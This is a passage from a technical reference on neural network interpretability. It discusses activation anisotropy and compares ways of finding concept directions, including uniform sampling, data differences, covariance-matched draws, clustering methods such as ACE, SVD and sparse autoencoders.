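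The exception was ResNet-50, another convolutional network, whose early layers were the most anisotropic. This may be partly because its blocks end in a ReLU, though Godey and colleagues don't discuss this. Janik and Sankaran studied a layer of GoogleNet, which also uses ReLU, so low cosine similarity in other convolutional networks is weak evidence about that layer.

Recent measurements show that anisotropy differs greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares the token vectors of six large language models and reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next most anisotropic. Anisotropy also depends on which of a model's vectors are measured. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that updates a running state as it reads. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, while averages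 of the same model's token outputs had one of 0.453. The sample is small, but the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Features that form a cone across the whole data set can still be spread evenly within small regions. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) describes transformers as anisotropic overall but close to isotropic locally. If so, uniform sampling may be reasonable for exploring variations around one input but poor for covering the whole feature space.

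### Disputes over the cause

According to an early explanation, training a language model to predict the next token repeatedly lowers the scores of very rare tokens, which pushes their vectors in a common direction. Work in 2021 described the result as a shared drift and found that the vectors became nearly isotropic once their mean was subtracted.

Godey and colleagues argued that this can't be the whole explanation. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary, yet some were even more anisotropic than ordinary models. The speech and image results also supported their argument. They suspected *self-attention*, the step in which a transformer computes how much each token draws on every other. This step takes inner products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In a BERT model, the average query and the average key moved in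 the same or opposite directions during training, which made the inner products larger and allowed attention to concentrate on a few tokens. However, they say that they established correlations rather than causes, and didn't prove that focused attention requires anisotropy.

Mamba's final states are nearly identical even though it has no self-attention, so a network can become extremely anisotropic without it. Attention may still contribute, since *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that the Pythia models, which are less anisotropic than other transformers, are still significantly more anisotropic than state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. This finding is compatible with Mamba's extreme anisotropy if the two results concern different vectors inside the models.

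Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on the training process in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They argue that vectors for frequent tokens stay close to a centre and vary mainly along a few directions, and that training then adjusts the weights mostly along those directions, which makes the model depend on them more. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less during training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance from the centre. The correlation was −0.2 in one EuroBERT model and 0.1 in a larger one, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

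It is also unclear whether anisotropy harms a model. In the comparison of 21 language models, the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families were among the most anisotropic, yet they were the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages. For a search over directions, the form of the anisotropy matters more than its cause. Subtracting the mean removes a shared drift but leaves the variation in Qwen3-8B just as concentrated in two directions.

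### What uniform reference directions do to p-values

In TCAV, the reference directions come from classifiers trained on random images, so they reflect how the feature vectors vary. Janik and Sankaran instead sample reference directions uniformly, which loses this connection to the data. This does little harm if the candidates are also sampled uniformly. If the candidates come from the data, the comparison can become far too easy or far too hard, depending on the score.

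A test against uniform random directions is too easy to pass if the score is the standard deviation of the sensitivities and the data and gradients both vary most along the same axis. Suppose d = 768 and half the variance of the gradients lies along that axis, with the rest spread evenly. A candidate whose cosine with the axis is only 0.2 has a standard deviation about four times that of a typical uniform direction. Fewer than one in ten million uniform directions would match it, so the candidate gets the smallest possible p-value. Any direction slightly aligned with the axis would pass, even if it represented no concept.

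The TCAV score can cause the opposite problem, because it counts only signs. If two gradients have a cosine c, a uniform direction has sensitivities of the same sign at both with probability

$$1 - \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

At c = 0.99, this is about 96%. If all of a class's gradients were this similar, and their differences were spread evenly over many dimensions, most uniform directions would score close to 0 or 1. About 43% would score at least 0.95, so a candidate scoring 0.95 would get a p-value of 0.43. The example is hypothetical because the cosines reported above are for feature vectors, not gradients.

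A test by Bernas and colleagues illustrates how easily directions taken from data can outperform random ones. For each layer and token they studied, they used PCA to find a few directions along which the activations varied early in training. They then measured how much of the gradient with respect to the weights lay along these directions, and compared this with 20 random subspaces of the same size, all perpendicular to the PCA directions. The PCA directions often captured more of the gradient than any of the 20 random subspaces, giving a p-value of 1/21, the lowest possible in this test.

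They interpret this as evidence that training favours those directions. But the weight gradient they measured is a sum of products, each with the centred activation vector as a factor. These products would be larger along directions with more variance even if the other factor were pure noise. Random subspaces with the same variance would have been a fairer reference, and one way to get closer to that is to draw directions that match the data's covariance.

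### What uniform sampling gets right

The main merit of uniform sampling is that it doesn't favour common concepts. Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) show why this matters in *Decompose the Model*. They looked for concepts in the image classifier ResNet50 using one feature vector from each of 50,000 images, taken at a single position in the image. Choosing the position at random would mostly have given them background such as sky, which appears in images of many classes. It would have given them fewer features such as a bird's beak, which matter more for telling the classes apart. They therefore chose each position with a probability proportional to its contribution to the network's output.

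They also describe background features, such as the sky, as densely clustered and features like the beak as spread over a broader, sparser region. If that is right, uniformly sampled directions would hit the beak's region more often than the sky's, while candidates drawn from random feature vectors would hit the sky's region more often. However, they give no measurements of the two regions.

Uniform sampling also doesn't favor high-variance directions, so it doesn't avoid the low-variance directions that encoded a sentence's language in Qwen3. But this is of little use in a large layer, where the samples don't land near any dense region.

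Uniform sampling also depends on the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's output by 100 and divide the weights applied to it by 100 without changing the network's answers. The feature vectors then vary much more along that unit's axis, and the network is a hundredth as sensitive to changes along it. Directions drawn uniformly after this rescaling therefore have different effects on the network from those drawn before it. Uniform sampling gives every activation equal weight, so the problem can be severe in practice when their scales differ widely. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports that in almost every layer of the speech model wav2vec2, the activation with the largest mean exceeds the next by several orders of magnitude.

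## How can candidates be drawn from where the data lie?

Every alternative to uniform sampling starts with unlabelled inputs. A researcher runs them through the network and uses the resulting feature vectors to build the proposal distribution. The candidates can be single feature vectors, differences between two of them, random draws with the same covariance as the feature vectors, or cluster centres. Uncited calculations below are again this reference's own.

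### Single feature vectors and differences

The most literal way to follow the data is to pick a feature vector at random and scale it to length one:

$$v = \frac{z_i}{\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

This fails in a layer whose feature vectors share a large offset. With an average cosine of 0.99, as in OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, two such candidates are typically about 8 degrees apart, so 500 draws give 500 near-copies of one direction. Subtracting the mean feature vector before scaling solves this. So does taking the difference between two randomly chosen feature vectors, which doesn't require an estimate of the mean:

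$$v = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert}$$

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim explain what such a difference contains. If concepts are directions, a feature vector is roughly a fixed offset b plus a sum of concept directions u_c, each multiplied by the strength f_c(z) of that concept in the input:

$$z \approx b + \sum_c f_c(z)\,u_c \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad z_i - z_j \approx \sum_c \big[f_c(z_i) - f_c(z_j)\big]\,u_c$$

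The offset cancels, and so does every concept that is equally strong in both inputs, leaving a mixture of concept directions. Suppose a picture of a zebra on grass has stripes at strength 3 and grass at strength 2, and a picture of a horse on a beach has sand at strength 4. The difference is 3 × stripes + 2 × grass − 4 × sand. If the three directions are perpendicular, its cosine with the stripes direction is 3/√29, or about 0.56. If the horse had stood on the same grass, only stripes would have remained. Lee and Heimersheim expect negative amounts, such as the sand here, to be less meaningful to the model.

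Real pairs differ in many more ways. *Do vision models know that three is three?* gives the example of a handwritten "2" and "3", which also differ in style and stroke width. To reduce these extra differences, the paper pairs the 2s with the 3s so that the total distance between partners in feature space is as small as possible. However, this requires knowing which images are 2s and which are 3s.

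Even a badly matched pair of inputs gives a better candidate direction than a uniform draw. Suppose each input contains 20 concepts, with none in common, and all 40 concept directions are perpendicular and equally strong. The difference between the inputs' activations then has a cosine of 1/√40, or 0.16, with each direction (negative for half). In a layer with 768 activations, the best of 500 uniform draws typically reaches only 0.11 with any given direction. A person can also look at the two inputs behind a difference, which may help them guess what it stands for.

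### Draws with the data's covariance

Another option is to draw from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ as the feature vectors. If L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ, and ε is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, the candidate is

$$v = \frac{L\varepsilon}{\lVert L\varepsilon\rVert}$$

High-variance directions are now drawn more often. In the earlier example with 20 dimensions and half the variance along one axis, the expected variance along a candidate drawn this way is about 3.9, compared with 1 for a uniform draw and a maximum of 10.

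Even in a very large layer, there is no need to compute Σ. Giving every input its own random weight ε_i produces the same distribution:

$$v \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\,(z_i - \bar z)$$

Written this way, a Gaussian draw combines all n inputs, whereas a difference combines only two. The two methods have the same covariance up to scale, but a Gaussian draw contains a little of nearly every concept in the data, so someone looking at the images furthest along it will rarely recognise a single theme. Gaussian draws are therefore probably more useful as reference directions than as candidates.

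### The GPT-2 comparison

To see how much these choices matter to a network, Lee and Heimersheim applied the KL-divergence test described earlier to five kinds of direction at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. In this table, x is the activation vector they pushed, z is another real one, and g is a Gaussian draw with the mean and covariance of real ones:

| Kind of direction | Before scaling to length one |
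|---|---|
| Uniform | a random point on the sphere |
| Towards a Gaussian point | g − x |
| Gaussian mixture | g₁ − g₂ |
| Towards a real activation | z − x |
| Real mixture | z₁ − z₂ |

Earlier experiments used the directions that start from x. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that pushes towards real activations changed GPT-2's output more than pushes towards Gaussian points. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports a similar result at layer 1. Across 1,000 pushes of each kind, the final-layer activations changed most abruptly at an average distance of about 21 for real targets and about 26 for Gaussian ones. One possible explanation is that real activations contain something important that the covariance leaves out.

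The newer comparison undermines this conclusion. A direction such as g − x includes −x, so moving along it partly erases what distinguishes this token from the average. When vectors are measured from the mean, −x accounts for about half of the direction's squared length. Directions containing −x changed the predictions more than the mixtures, which don't contain it. Real and Gaussian mixtures barely differed in effect, but Gaussian mixtures had a clearly larger effect than uniform directions.

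Much of the advantage of real data over uniform directions therefore seems to come from the covariance alone. If a researcher only wants directions that affect the output, Gaussian draws should work about as well as differences between real activations. The experiment did not test which of these two kinds of direction people find easier to interpret.

The choice of baseline also affected the results for sparse autoencoders. Their latents' directions all had more effect than uniformly random directions, but some had less effect than directions drawn from the Gaussian mixtures, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many latents it used at once. Researchers had been puzzled that replacing an activation vector with an autoencoder's reconstruction disturbed the predictions much more than a uniformly random error of the same size. Most of that gap disappeared when the comparison used the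 mixtures instead, though the result varied between layers.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated some of the experiments with 15 million tokens instead of two million and got the same result. They caution that they mostly compared averages, and that the pattern was less clear in the individual curves they examined.

### Results from larger models

Parts of this picture hold for larger models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, has plateaus like those around GPT-2's activations, but found none in untrained models. *Activation plateaus* (2025) traced similar plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. These experiments moved from one real activation vector to another, so they don't show whether such moves differ from uniform ones.

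In the closest follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They built candidate directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the differences between the two sets of activations. Their most stringent control instead averages 30 activation differences between randomly paired texts, so the result has the data's covariance but no common theme. This average is also close to a Gaussian draw, by the central limit theorem.

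Instead of comparing effect sizes, they tested whether a model treats certain directions as special. They modelled the response to a push a as

$$R(a) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|u_i\cdot a|^p\Big)$$

where the u_i are directions, the weights w_i are the model's sensitivities to them, and F is some function of the sum. If p = 2, no particular set of directions is special. If p is larger, a push split between two of the directions has to be longer to get the same response.

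The fitted exponent was about 2.3 for the directions from matched prompts, and about 2 for uniform directions and for the principal components of the activations. Since principal components follow the data's variance as closely as any direction can, following the data is evidently not enough to find directions that the model treats as special. But the effect is small even for the matched prompts. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long, which is only about 5% longer at p = 2.3.

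### Cluster centres and ACE

Averaging can also help to isolate a concept. If a researcher groups similar feature vectors and takes each group's average, whatever the members share remains, and the rest tends to cancel. With m_k for the average of cluster k, the candidate is

$$v_k = \frac{m_k - \bar z}{\lVert m_k - \bar z\rVert}$$

Suppose that, after subtracting the overall mean, each member consists of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3. A single member has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared direction. Averaging 100 members shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.3 and raises the cosine to 0.96.

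The best-known early method of this kind is Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in the image classifier Inception-V3, as follows:

1. Take 50 images of a class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments tend to capture objects and the fine ones textures.
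2. Bring every segment to the size that the network expects and record its feature vector at a late layer.
3. Sort the 7,250 segments into 25 clusters with k-means, and keep only the 40 segments nearest each centre.
4. Discard clusters with too few segments or segments from too few images.
5. Use each remaining cluster as a set of concept images for TCAV, and rank the clusters by their scores.

The final direction comes from TCAV's linear classifier rather than from the cluster centre. Clustering replaces only the work of collecting examples.

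Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters on 30 people. Participants asked to find the odd one out among six images were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. They also preferred four segments of one concept to four random segments of the same class 95.6% of the time. They agreed less when asked to describe a concept in one word, with 56% on average choosing the most common word or a synonym.

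These are good results, but step 3 made them easier to achieve by keeping only the segments closest to a centre, at most 1,000 of the 7,250, so participants saw the most typical examples. Users of ConceptExplainer, which applied the same kind of method three years later, came across concepts with no recognisable theme. Ghorbani and colleagues also mention occasional incoherent clusters and apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea.

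ACE could also find concepts a user might not have thought to test. For basketball pictures, players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training images and found jerseys in 48.

Step 4 favours common material. It keeps a cluster found in a quarter of the images or fewer only if the cluster has more than 100 segments. This is meant to remove irrelevant material, such as grass that appears in a single photograph of a police van. But it would normally also remove a watermark that appears in five of the 50 photographs, even if the network relied on it heavily.

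### Choosing which patches to cluster

Most methods that cluster patches must decide which patches to include. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim and colleagues sampled patches in proportion to their contribution to the output. Consider a made-up bird photograph with 49 patches, 40 of sky that contribute 0.1 each and nine of the bird that contribute 1 each. Uniform sampling would pick a sky patch 82% of the time, compared with 31% (4/13) under their rule.

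They then used bisecting k-means, which starts with a single cluster and keeps splitting clusters in two until it reaches a set number. They chose it to suit the uneven density of the feature vectors. How well it covers the sparse regions depends on which cluster it splits next. Always splitting the cluster with the most members would put many centres on the sky, whereas splitting the most spread-out one would favour features such as beaks.

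The number of clusters was eight times the number of channels in the layer. The last stage of ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, which gives 16,384 clusters for 50,000 feature vectors, or about three vectors per cluster. Averaging three vectors can't remove much unrelated material, so many of these centres are probably little better than single feature vectors.

Kim and colleagues compared their clusters with a sparse autoencoder and with classic dictionary learning, an older method that builds vectors from a few learned directions. They added or removed concepts in order of importance and measured how the network's predictions changed. Clustering did best in most layers, although the autoencoder did better in the later ones. They found the autoencoder's concepts in those layers more ambiguous, but based this on their own impression of examples. They compared extraction methods, so the results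 don't show how much the choice of patches contributed.

Researchers can also keep every patch and weight it instead. *CLEAR-HPV* (2026), a method for studying tissue slides of tumours linked to human papillomavirus, has one version that treats all tiles of a slide equally. Another version uses the classifier's attention weights, the numbers α_i that determine how much each tile counts towards its answer. In weighted k-means, a cluster's centre becomes

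$$m_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in k} \alpha_i z_i}{\sum_{i \in k}\alpha_i}$$

so tiles with large weights pull the centre towards themselves.

### Clustering changes instead of images

Cutting images into segments works only if concepts occupy separate regions. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) rejected the approach for photographs of skin lesions because the relevant features overlap.

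Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, avoid segments by clustering differences between whole images. Their method, CDLC, uses an image generator to make a counterfactual of each skin-lesion photograph, a version altered just enough for a classifier to assign it to a different class. An encoder compresses each version to 4,096 numbers, and CDLC subtracts one set from the other and scales the difference to length one. It then groups the differences for each target class by their angles (spherical k-means) and uses the cluster centres as directions. This applies the difference rule to much better matched pairs, since both images show the same lesion.

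The directions lie in the image generator's compressed space rather than the classifier's feature space. Their advantage is that a decoder can turn a step along one into a picture. The paper presents six directions, one for each of six diagnoses, and a step along them raised the classifier's probability for the intended diagnosis in 70 to 85% of test images. Each rate is the highest from five step lengths tested for that direction. The rates would be easier to interpret alongside those of random directions tuned in the same way.

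The changes in the pictures often matched features that dermatologists look for, such as asymmetric pigmentation in melanoma. But many directions also turned the lesion pink or purple regardless of the diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues can't say whether this comes from the generator, the classifier or real differences in colour, and they call for clinical validation.

Differences between randomly ordered pairs average to zero, but the differences for melanoma all lead from "not melanoma" to "melanoma", so they have a common component, which is another form of the shared offset. The eight melanoma centres have an average cosine of 0.68 with each other, so on average at least 72% of their squared length lies along a single direction. Subtracting the mean difference before clustering would make it easier to see how the centres differ.

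CDLC found no reliable directions for ordinary moles (nevi), even though they were the most common class. To find a direction towards a class, the method alters images that the classifier assigns to other classes, and there were too few such images for moles. The sampling rule, as well as the data, therefore affects what is rare among the draws.

### Common and rare concepts

Sampling from the data usually yields mostly common material, such as sky, and few examples of rare concepts. If a concept is present in one feature vector in a thousand, 500 draws of single vectors have a 61% chance of missing it entirely. Drawing 500 differences, which uses 1,000 vectors, lowers that chance to 37%. A Gaussian draw always contains some of the concept, but very little, because an on-or-off concept present in a share q of the data contributes a variance proportional to q(1 − q). That variance is 250 times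 smaller for this concept than for an equally strong one present in half the data.

Weighting patches by their contribution to the output makes common but irrelevant material less likely to be drawn. It helps less with a concept that matters greatly in only a few images, because each image still gets only one draw.

A more direct solution is to weight the draws by region. Suppose a researcher has divided the feature vectors into regions, and region k contains a share ρ_k of them. The researcher picks a region with probability

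$$q_k = \frac{\rho_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j \rho_j^{\beta}}$$

and then a random feature vector inside it. Setting β = 1 gives draws proportional to density, and β = 0 gives every region the same number. This is how 500 draws would fall in a made-up collection with four regions:

| Region | Share of the data | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 80% | 400 | 283 | 125 |
| Grass | 15% | 75 | 122 | 125 |
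| Wheels | 4% | 20 | 63 | 125 |
| Beaks | 1% | 5 | 32 | 125 |

With β = 0.5, beaks get six times as many draws as with β = 1, and sky still gets more than half of all draws. Even sampling with β = 0 differs from sampling uniformly on the sphere, because every draw lands where there are data.

The best β depends on how many concepts each region contains, which nobody knows before the search. Setting β = 0 could waste 125 draws on a region of a few damaged photographs, the kind of cluster that ACE's rules are meant to remove. The allocation of draws also depends on how the clustering divides the data. If it splits the sky into 30 regions and puts beaks in one, β = 0 gives the sky 30 times as many draws as the beaks.

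Ordinary k-means tends to produce such divisions in high dimensions. In a classical result on approximating data with a finite set of points, the best positions for a very large number of centres have a density proportional to the data's density raised to the power d/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions. For regions of equal size, this exponent plays the role of β. It is 0.5 in two dimensions but 0.997 in 768, so using the centres themselves as candidates would favour common material almost as strongly as drawing feature vectors at random. If the data vary along only a few directions, the relevant dimension is lower and k-means gives rare material a larger share.

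## Can directions be found by fitting the activations?

Candidates drawn from the data are chosen one at a time, so even 500 of them may not cover the layer. Other methods choose a set of directions together, so that the set reconstructs the feature vectors or describes them simply. Calculations below without a named source were done for this reference.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write most of these methods in one form. The feature vectors are the rows of a matrix A, the directions are the rows of a matrix D, and the aim is to find Z and D such that

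$$A \approx ZD$$

Each row a of A is one feature vector, and the matching row z of Z contains its *codes*, the amounts of each direction that it needs. (Elsewhere z stands for the feature vector itself.) Written out for one input, a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c. The methods all try to make the squared error small, and they differ in what they allow Z and D to be:

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
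| k-means, as in ACE | each input has a code of 1 for one direction and 0 for the rest |
| PCA | the directions are perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no code and no component of a direction is negative |
| Archetypal analysis | each direction is a weighted average of real feature vectors |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes the codes, and only a few are non-zero |

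The constraints matter because a good fit alone can't identify the directions. For any invertible matrix M,

$$ZD = (ZM^{-1})(MD)$$

so the directions MD fit the activations exactly as well as D does. Whether a method finds concepts therefore depends on whether its constraint is true of concepts.

### Perpendicular directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is PCA without subtracting the mean. It factors the activation matrix A as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions and Σ gives the size of the data along each. For any k, the first k directions reconstruct A with the lowest squared error possible for k directions.

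Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, applied it to a late layer of Inception-V3, using one in every hundred ImageNet training images and averaging each channel over all positions. A direction with large variation may have no effect on the output, so they ranked the directions again. For direction v_j, the new score multiplies the sensitivity by the position along the direction and averages over the inputs:

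$$g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\nabla f(a_i)\cdot v_j\big)\,\big(a_i\cdot v_j\big)$$

They then compared this average for a class with its values for images of other classes, and took the direction that stood out most. Reversing v_j doesn't change the score, because both factors change sign. This is useful because SVD leaves the sign of each direction undetermined, and a TCAV score would depend on that sign.

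Thirty people judged the top direction for each of ten classes. Shown four image regions from one direction and one from another, they picked the odd one out 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. More than 91% agreed with labels that other participants had proposed. This is an easier test than the one in the ACE study, which measured whether people came up with the same label independently. Only the top direction for each class was tested, so the results give little evidence about how understandable the remaining directions are.

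Graziani and colleagues also used the directions to look for problem images, by flagging images whose positions along a direction were unusual. The flagged training images included a drawing of a weasel that the network took for a comic book, a close-up of ants on wood that it took for a cliff, and a picture labelled "shovel" that also showed a lawn mower. These finds are useful, but the difference in accuracy was small. The network was right on 90% of the flagged images and 93% of the others. It was right on 92% of the images flagged using a random neuron or a random direction.

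Even that small advantage is doubtful. The paper reports 184 errors among the flagged images and equates this with 1.8% of the sample, which implies a sample of about 10,200 images. It flagged 23% of these, or about 2,350, so the accuracy for flagged images was 92%, the same as for random directions. On 1,000 new images, the accuracy was 73% for flagged images and 78% for the rest, but only about 220 images were flagged, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

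The directions compared better with random choices when the researchers removed concepts from the network. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), a longer paper by mostly the same group, they set to zero the weights most closely linked to a class's top five directions. This lowered accuracy on new images from 76.2% to 67.6%, while zeroing random weights lowered it only to 73.4%.

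The longer paper also describes a direction for "police van" that responded both to parts of vans and to the chests and paws of dogs. Another combined babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Graziani and colleagues clustered the images furthest along each such direction and replaced it with one direction per cluster. For most of their directions, the images formed a single cluster, whereas those for individual neurons more often formed several. The new directions were no longer perpendicular, which the method had originally required in order to keep concepts apart.

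### A basis in which few detectors respond

If a method keeps as many perpendicular directions as the layer has dimensions, every rotation of those directions fits the activations perfectly, so the method needs a criterion other than error to choose between rotations. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) choose the rotation in which few directions respond to any one image patch. A patch from a picture of a red car contains a car and the colour red, but no plane, sky or tree. If each direction detects one concept, nearly all of them should not respond to that patch.

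Each direction w_i gets a threshold b, and a sigmoid function σ turns a patch's position along the direction into an output between 0 and 1. A margin M sets how abrupt the change is:

$$y_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot a - b}{M}\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The loss is the entropy of the detector outputs, averaged over all patches. With three detectors, outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.57 bits, while three equal outputs give the maximum of 1.58 bits.

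This loss can be low in two unwanted cases, so the method adds two more losses. Outputs of 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 also give 0.57 bits, although no detector has responded strongly, so a second loss pushes the largest output towards 1. One detector could also respond to every patch, so a third loss penalises detectors that respond to too few. Without this third loss, the new directions matched annotated concepts less well overall than the network's own neurons did. With it, they did better in both networks where the researchers tested this.

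The third loss makes rare concepts harder to find. In one setting, 512 detectors were together supposed to account for 70% of the patches, so each had to account for about 0.14%. A detector that responded only to something present in one patch in 10,000 would incur more than 90% of the maximum penalty.

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their unsupervised directions with 660 directions trained on annotated examples. The unsupervised set had more overlap with annotated regions, summed over all directions, but covered fewer distinct concepts because several directions often had the same label. This may mean that a concept such as "car" occupies more than one direction, in which case training a single direction per label would miss some of it.

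The paper supports requiring perpendicular directions by reporting that the supervised directions are already close to perpendicular, with average angles of 86 and 88 degrees in the two networks. However, random directions in 512 dimensions have an average angle of 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 degrees, so nearly any large set of directions would be close to perpendicular on average. The smallest angles, 46 and 58 degrees, are more informative. Chance would almost never produce angles that small, so they suggest that some concepts have overlapping directions.

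### Subspaces

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, drop the assumption that a concept is a single direction. They define it as a linear subspace, which can have several dimensions, and find it in two steps:

1. Write each feature vector as a combination of as few other feature vectors as possible, and group the vectors that use one another.
2. Run a PCA within each group, and keep as many components as a rule for estimating the group's dimension suggests.

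The first step can group vectors that are far apart. For example, (1, 1, 0) equals 0.2 × (5, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5, 0), so all three vectors lie in one plane, but k-means could separate them because it groups by distance.

At a network's last hidden layer, where only averaging and a linear classifier follow, the subspaces also divide up the prediction. If a^l is the part of a feature vector in subspace l, and w is the weight vector of a class, then the class's logit is, apart from a constant,

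$$a\cdot w = \sum_{l} a^{l}\cdot w$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept, except for a remainder, which comes from the part of the space perpendicular to all the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues present the exact sum as a guarantee that the concepts relate to the model's actual reasoning. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because with the remainder included, the terms would add up just as exactly for subspaces chosen at random. A separate completeness score measures the more important quantity, which is how much of the prediction the concepts cover without the remainder.

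"Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD)" reports that its method reaches a given completeness with far fewer concepts than methods that use single directions. One MCD concept can have many dimensions, so it would be fairer to compare sets with the same total number of dimensions. Splitting a vector uniquely among the concept subspaces also requires a stronger condition than the paper assumes. The paper requires that no two subspaces overlap except at zero, but three different lines through the origin of a plane meet this condition and still allow many ways to split a vector among them.

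A subspace is harder to use than a direction in the tests described so far. Measuring sensitivity requires a single direction to step along, and a user looking at the top images for a subspace has to interpret several components at once. But a days-of-the-week circle requires two dimensions, so a single direction is probably not enough for some concepts.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Most of these methods use the same direction both to measure a concept and to add more of it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses a separate direction for each.

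Suppose a feature vector contains an amount α of a concept with direction s = (1, 0) and an amount β of something unrelated with direction (1, 1). If α = 3 and β = 2, the feature vector is (5, 2). Its inner product with s is 5, which mixes the two amounts. Its inner product with w = (1, −1) is 3, exactly the amount of the concept, because w is perpendicular to the unrelated direction. So w is the direction for reading the concept and s is the direction for writing it, and the two are 45 degrees apart. Adding w to the feature vector gives (6, 1), which raises α by 2 but also lowers β by 1.

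TCAV's concept direction is the normal to the decision boundary of a classifier trained to detect the concept from activations. But TCAV uses this direction to measure how the model's output changes when the concept increases. A stripes direction could therefore have a high sensitivity because a step along it also removes something that lowers the zebra score.

Given a reading direction, one can estimate the writing direction from how the activations vary with the reading r = w · a:

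$$\hat s = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a, r]}{\mathrm{var}[r]}$$

The formula assumes that concepts vary independently, but they often don't, since a patch of a car is rarely a patch of a tree. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore apply the formula only to patches in which the detector has found the concept. They learn the reading directions much as in the 2023 method, except that each should be perpendicular to the writing directions of all other concepts rather than to the other reading directions.

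The method also makes some use of the network's later layers. For each patch, it finds a nearby point that lies on every detector's decision boundary, and adjusts the directions to make the network's class probabilities there as even as possible. This assumes that the network gives all classes equal probability when no concept is clearly present or absent.

In a synthetic test with three concepts in eight dimensions, the method recovered the writing directions almost perfectly. The three concepts were equally common, so the test doesn't show what happens to rare ones. For real networks the researchers labelled the detectors with Broden's annotations. These are the results for 512 directions in ResNet18, where influence is the average effect of a push across all directions and classes:

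| Directions | Distinct concepts | Detectors active per patch | Precision | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 63 | 10.05 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Single neurons | 204 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Direction pairs | 269 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The learned pairs cover the most concepts, and their detectors are the most precise, though in VGG16 they are only about as precise as single neurons. The low number of active detectors is less impressive because the method trains for it directly.

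PCA comes last for interpretability but first for influence, and it was also first or tied for first on that second measure in three of the other four networks. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a less interpretable direction affects more classes than an interpretable one because it mixes several concepts. If so, ranking directions by their average effect over all classes will tend to favor those that mix concepts.

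### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

PCA can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions. Networks may well represent more concepts than that, which is possible if only a few are present in any one input. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are built for this case and typically have 16 to 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions.

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* computes a code for each latent, using a function f that sets most codes to zero. The *decoder* multiplies each latent's direction by its code and adds up the results:

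$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \textstyle\sum_j |z_j|\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on using latents. A higher λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes the SAE understate the strength of every concept it finds. If a single latent has exactly the right direction for a concept of strength s, the loss is lowest at z = s − λ/2 rather than at z = s.

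Later designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest codes for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a code to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

### The price of leaving a concept out

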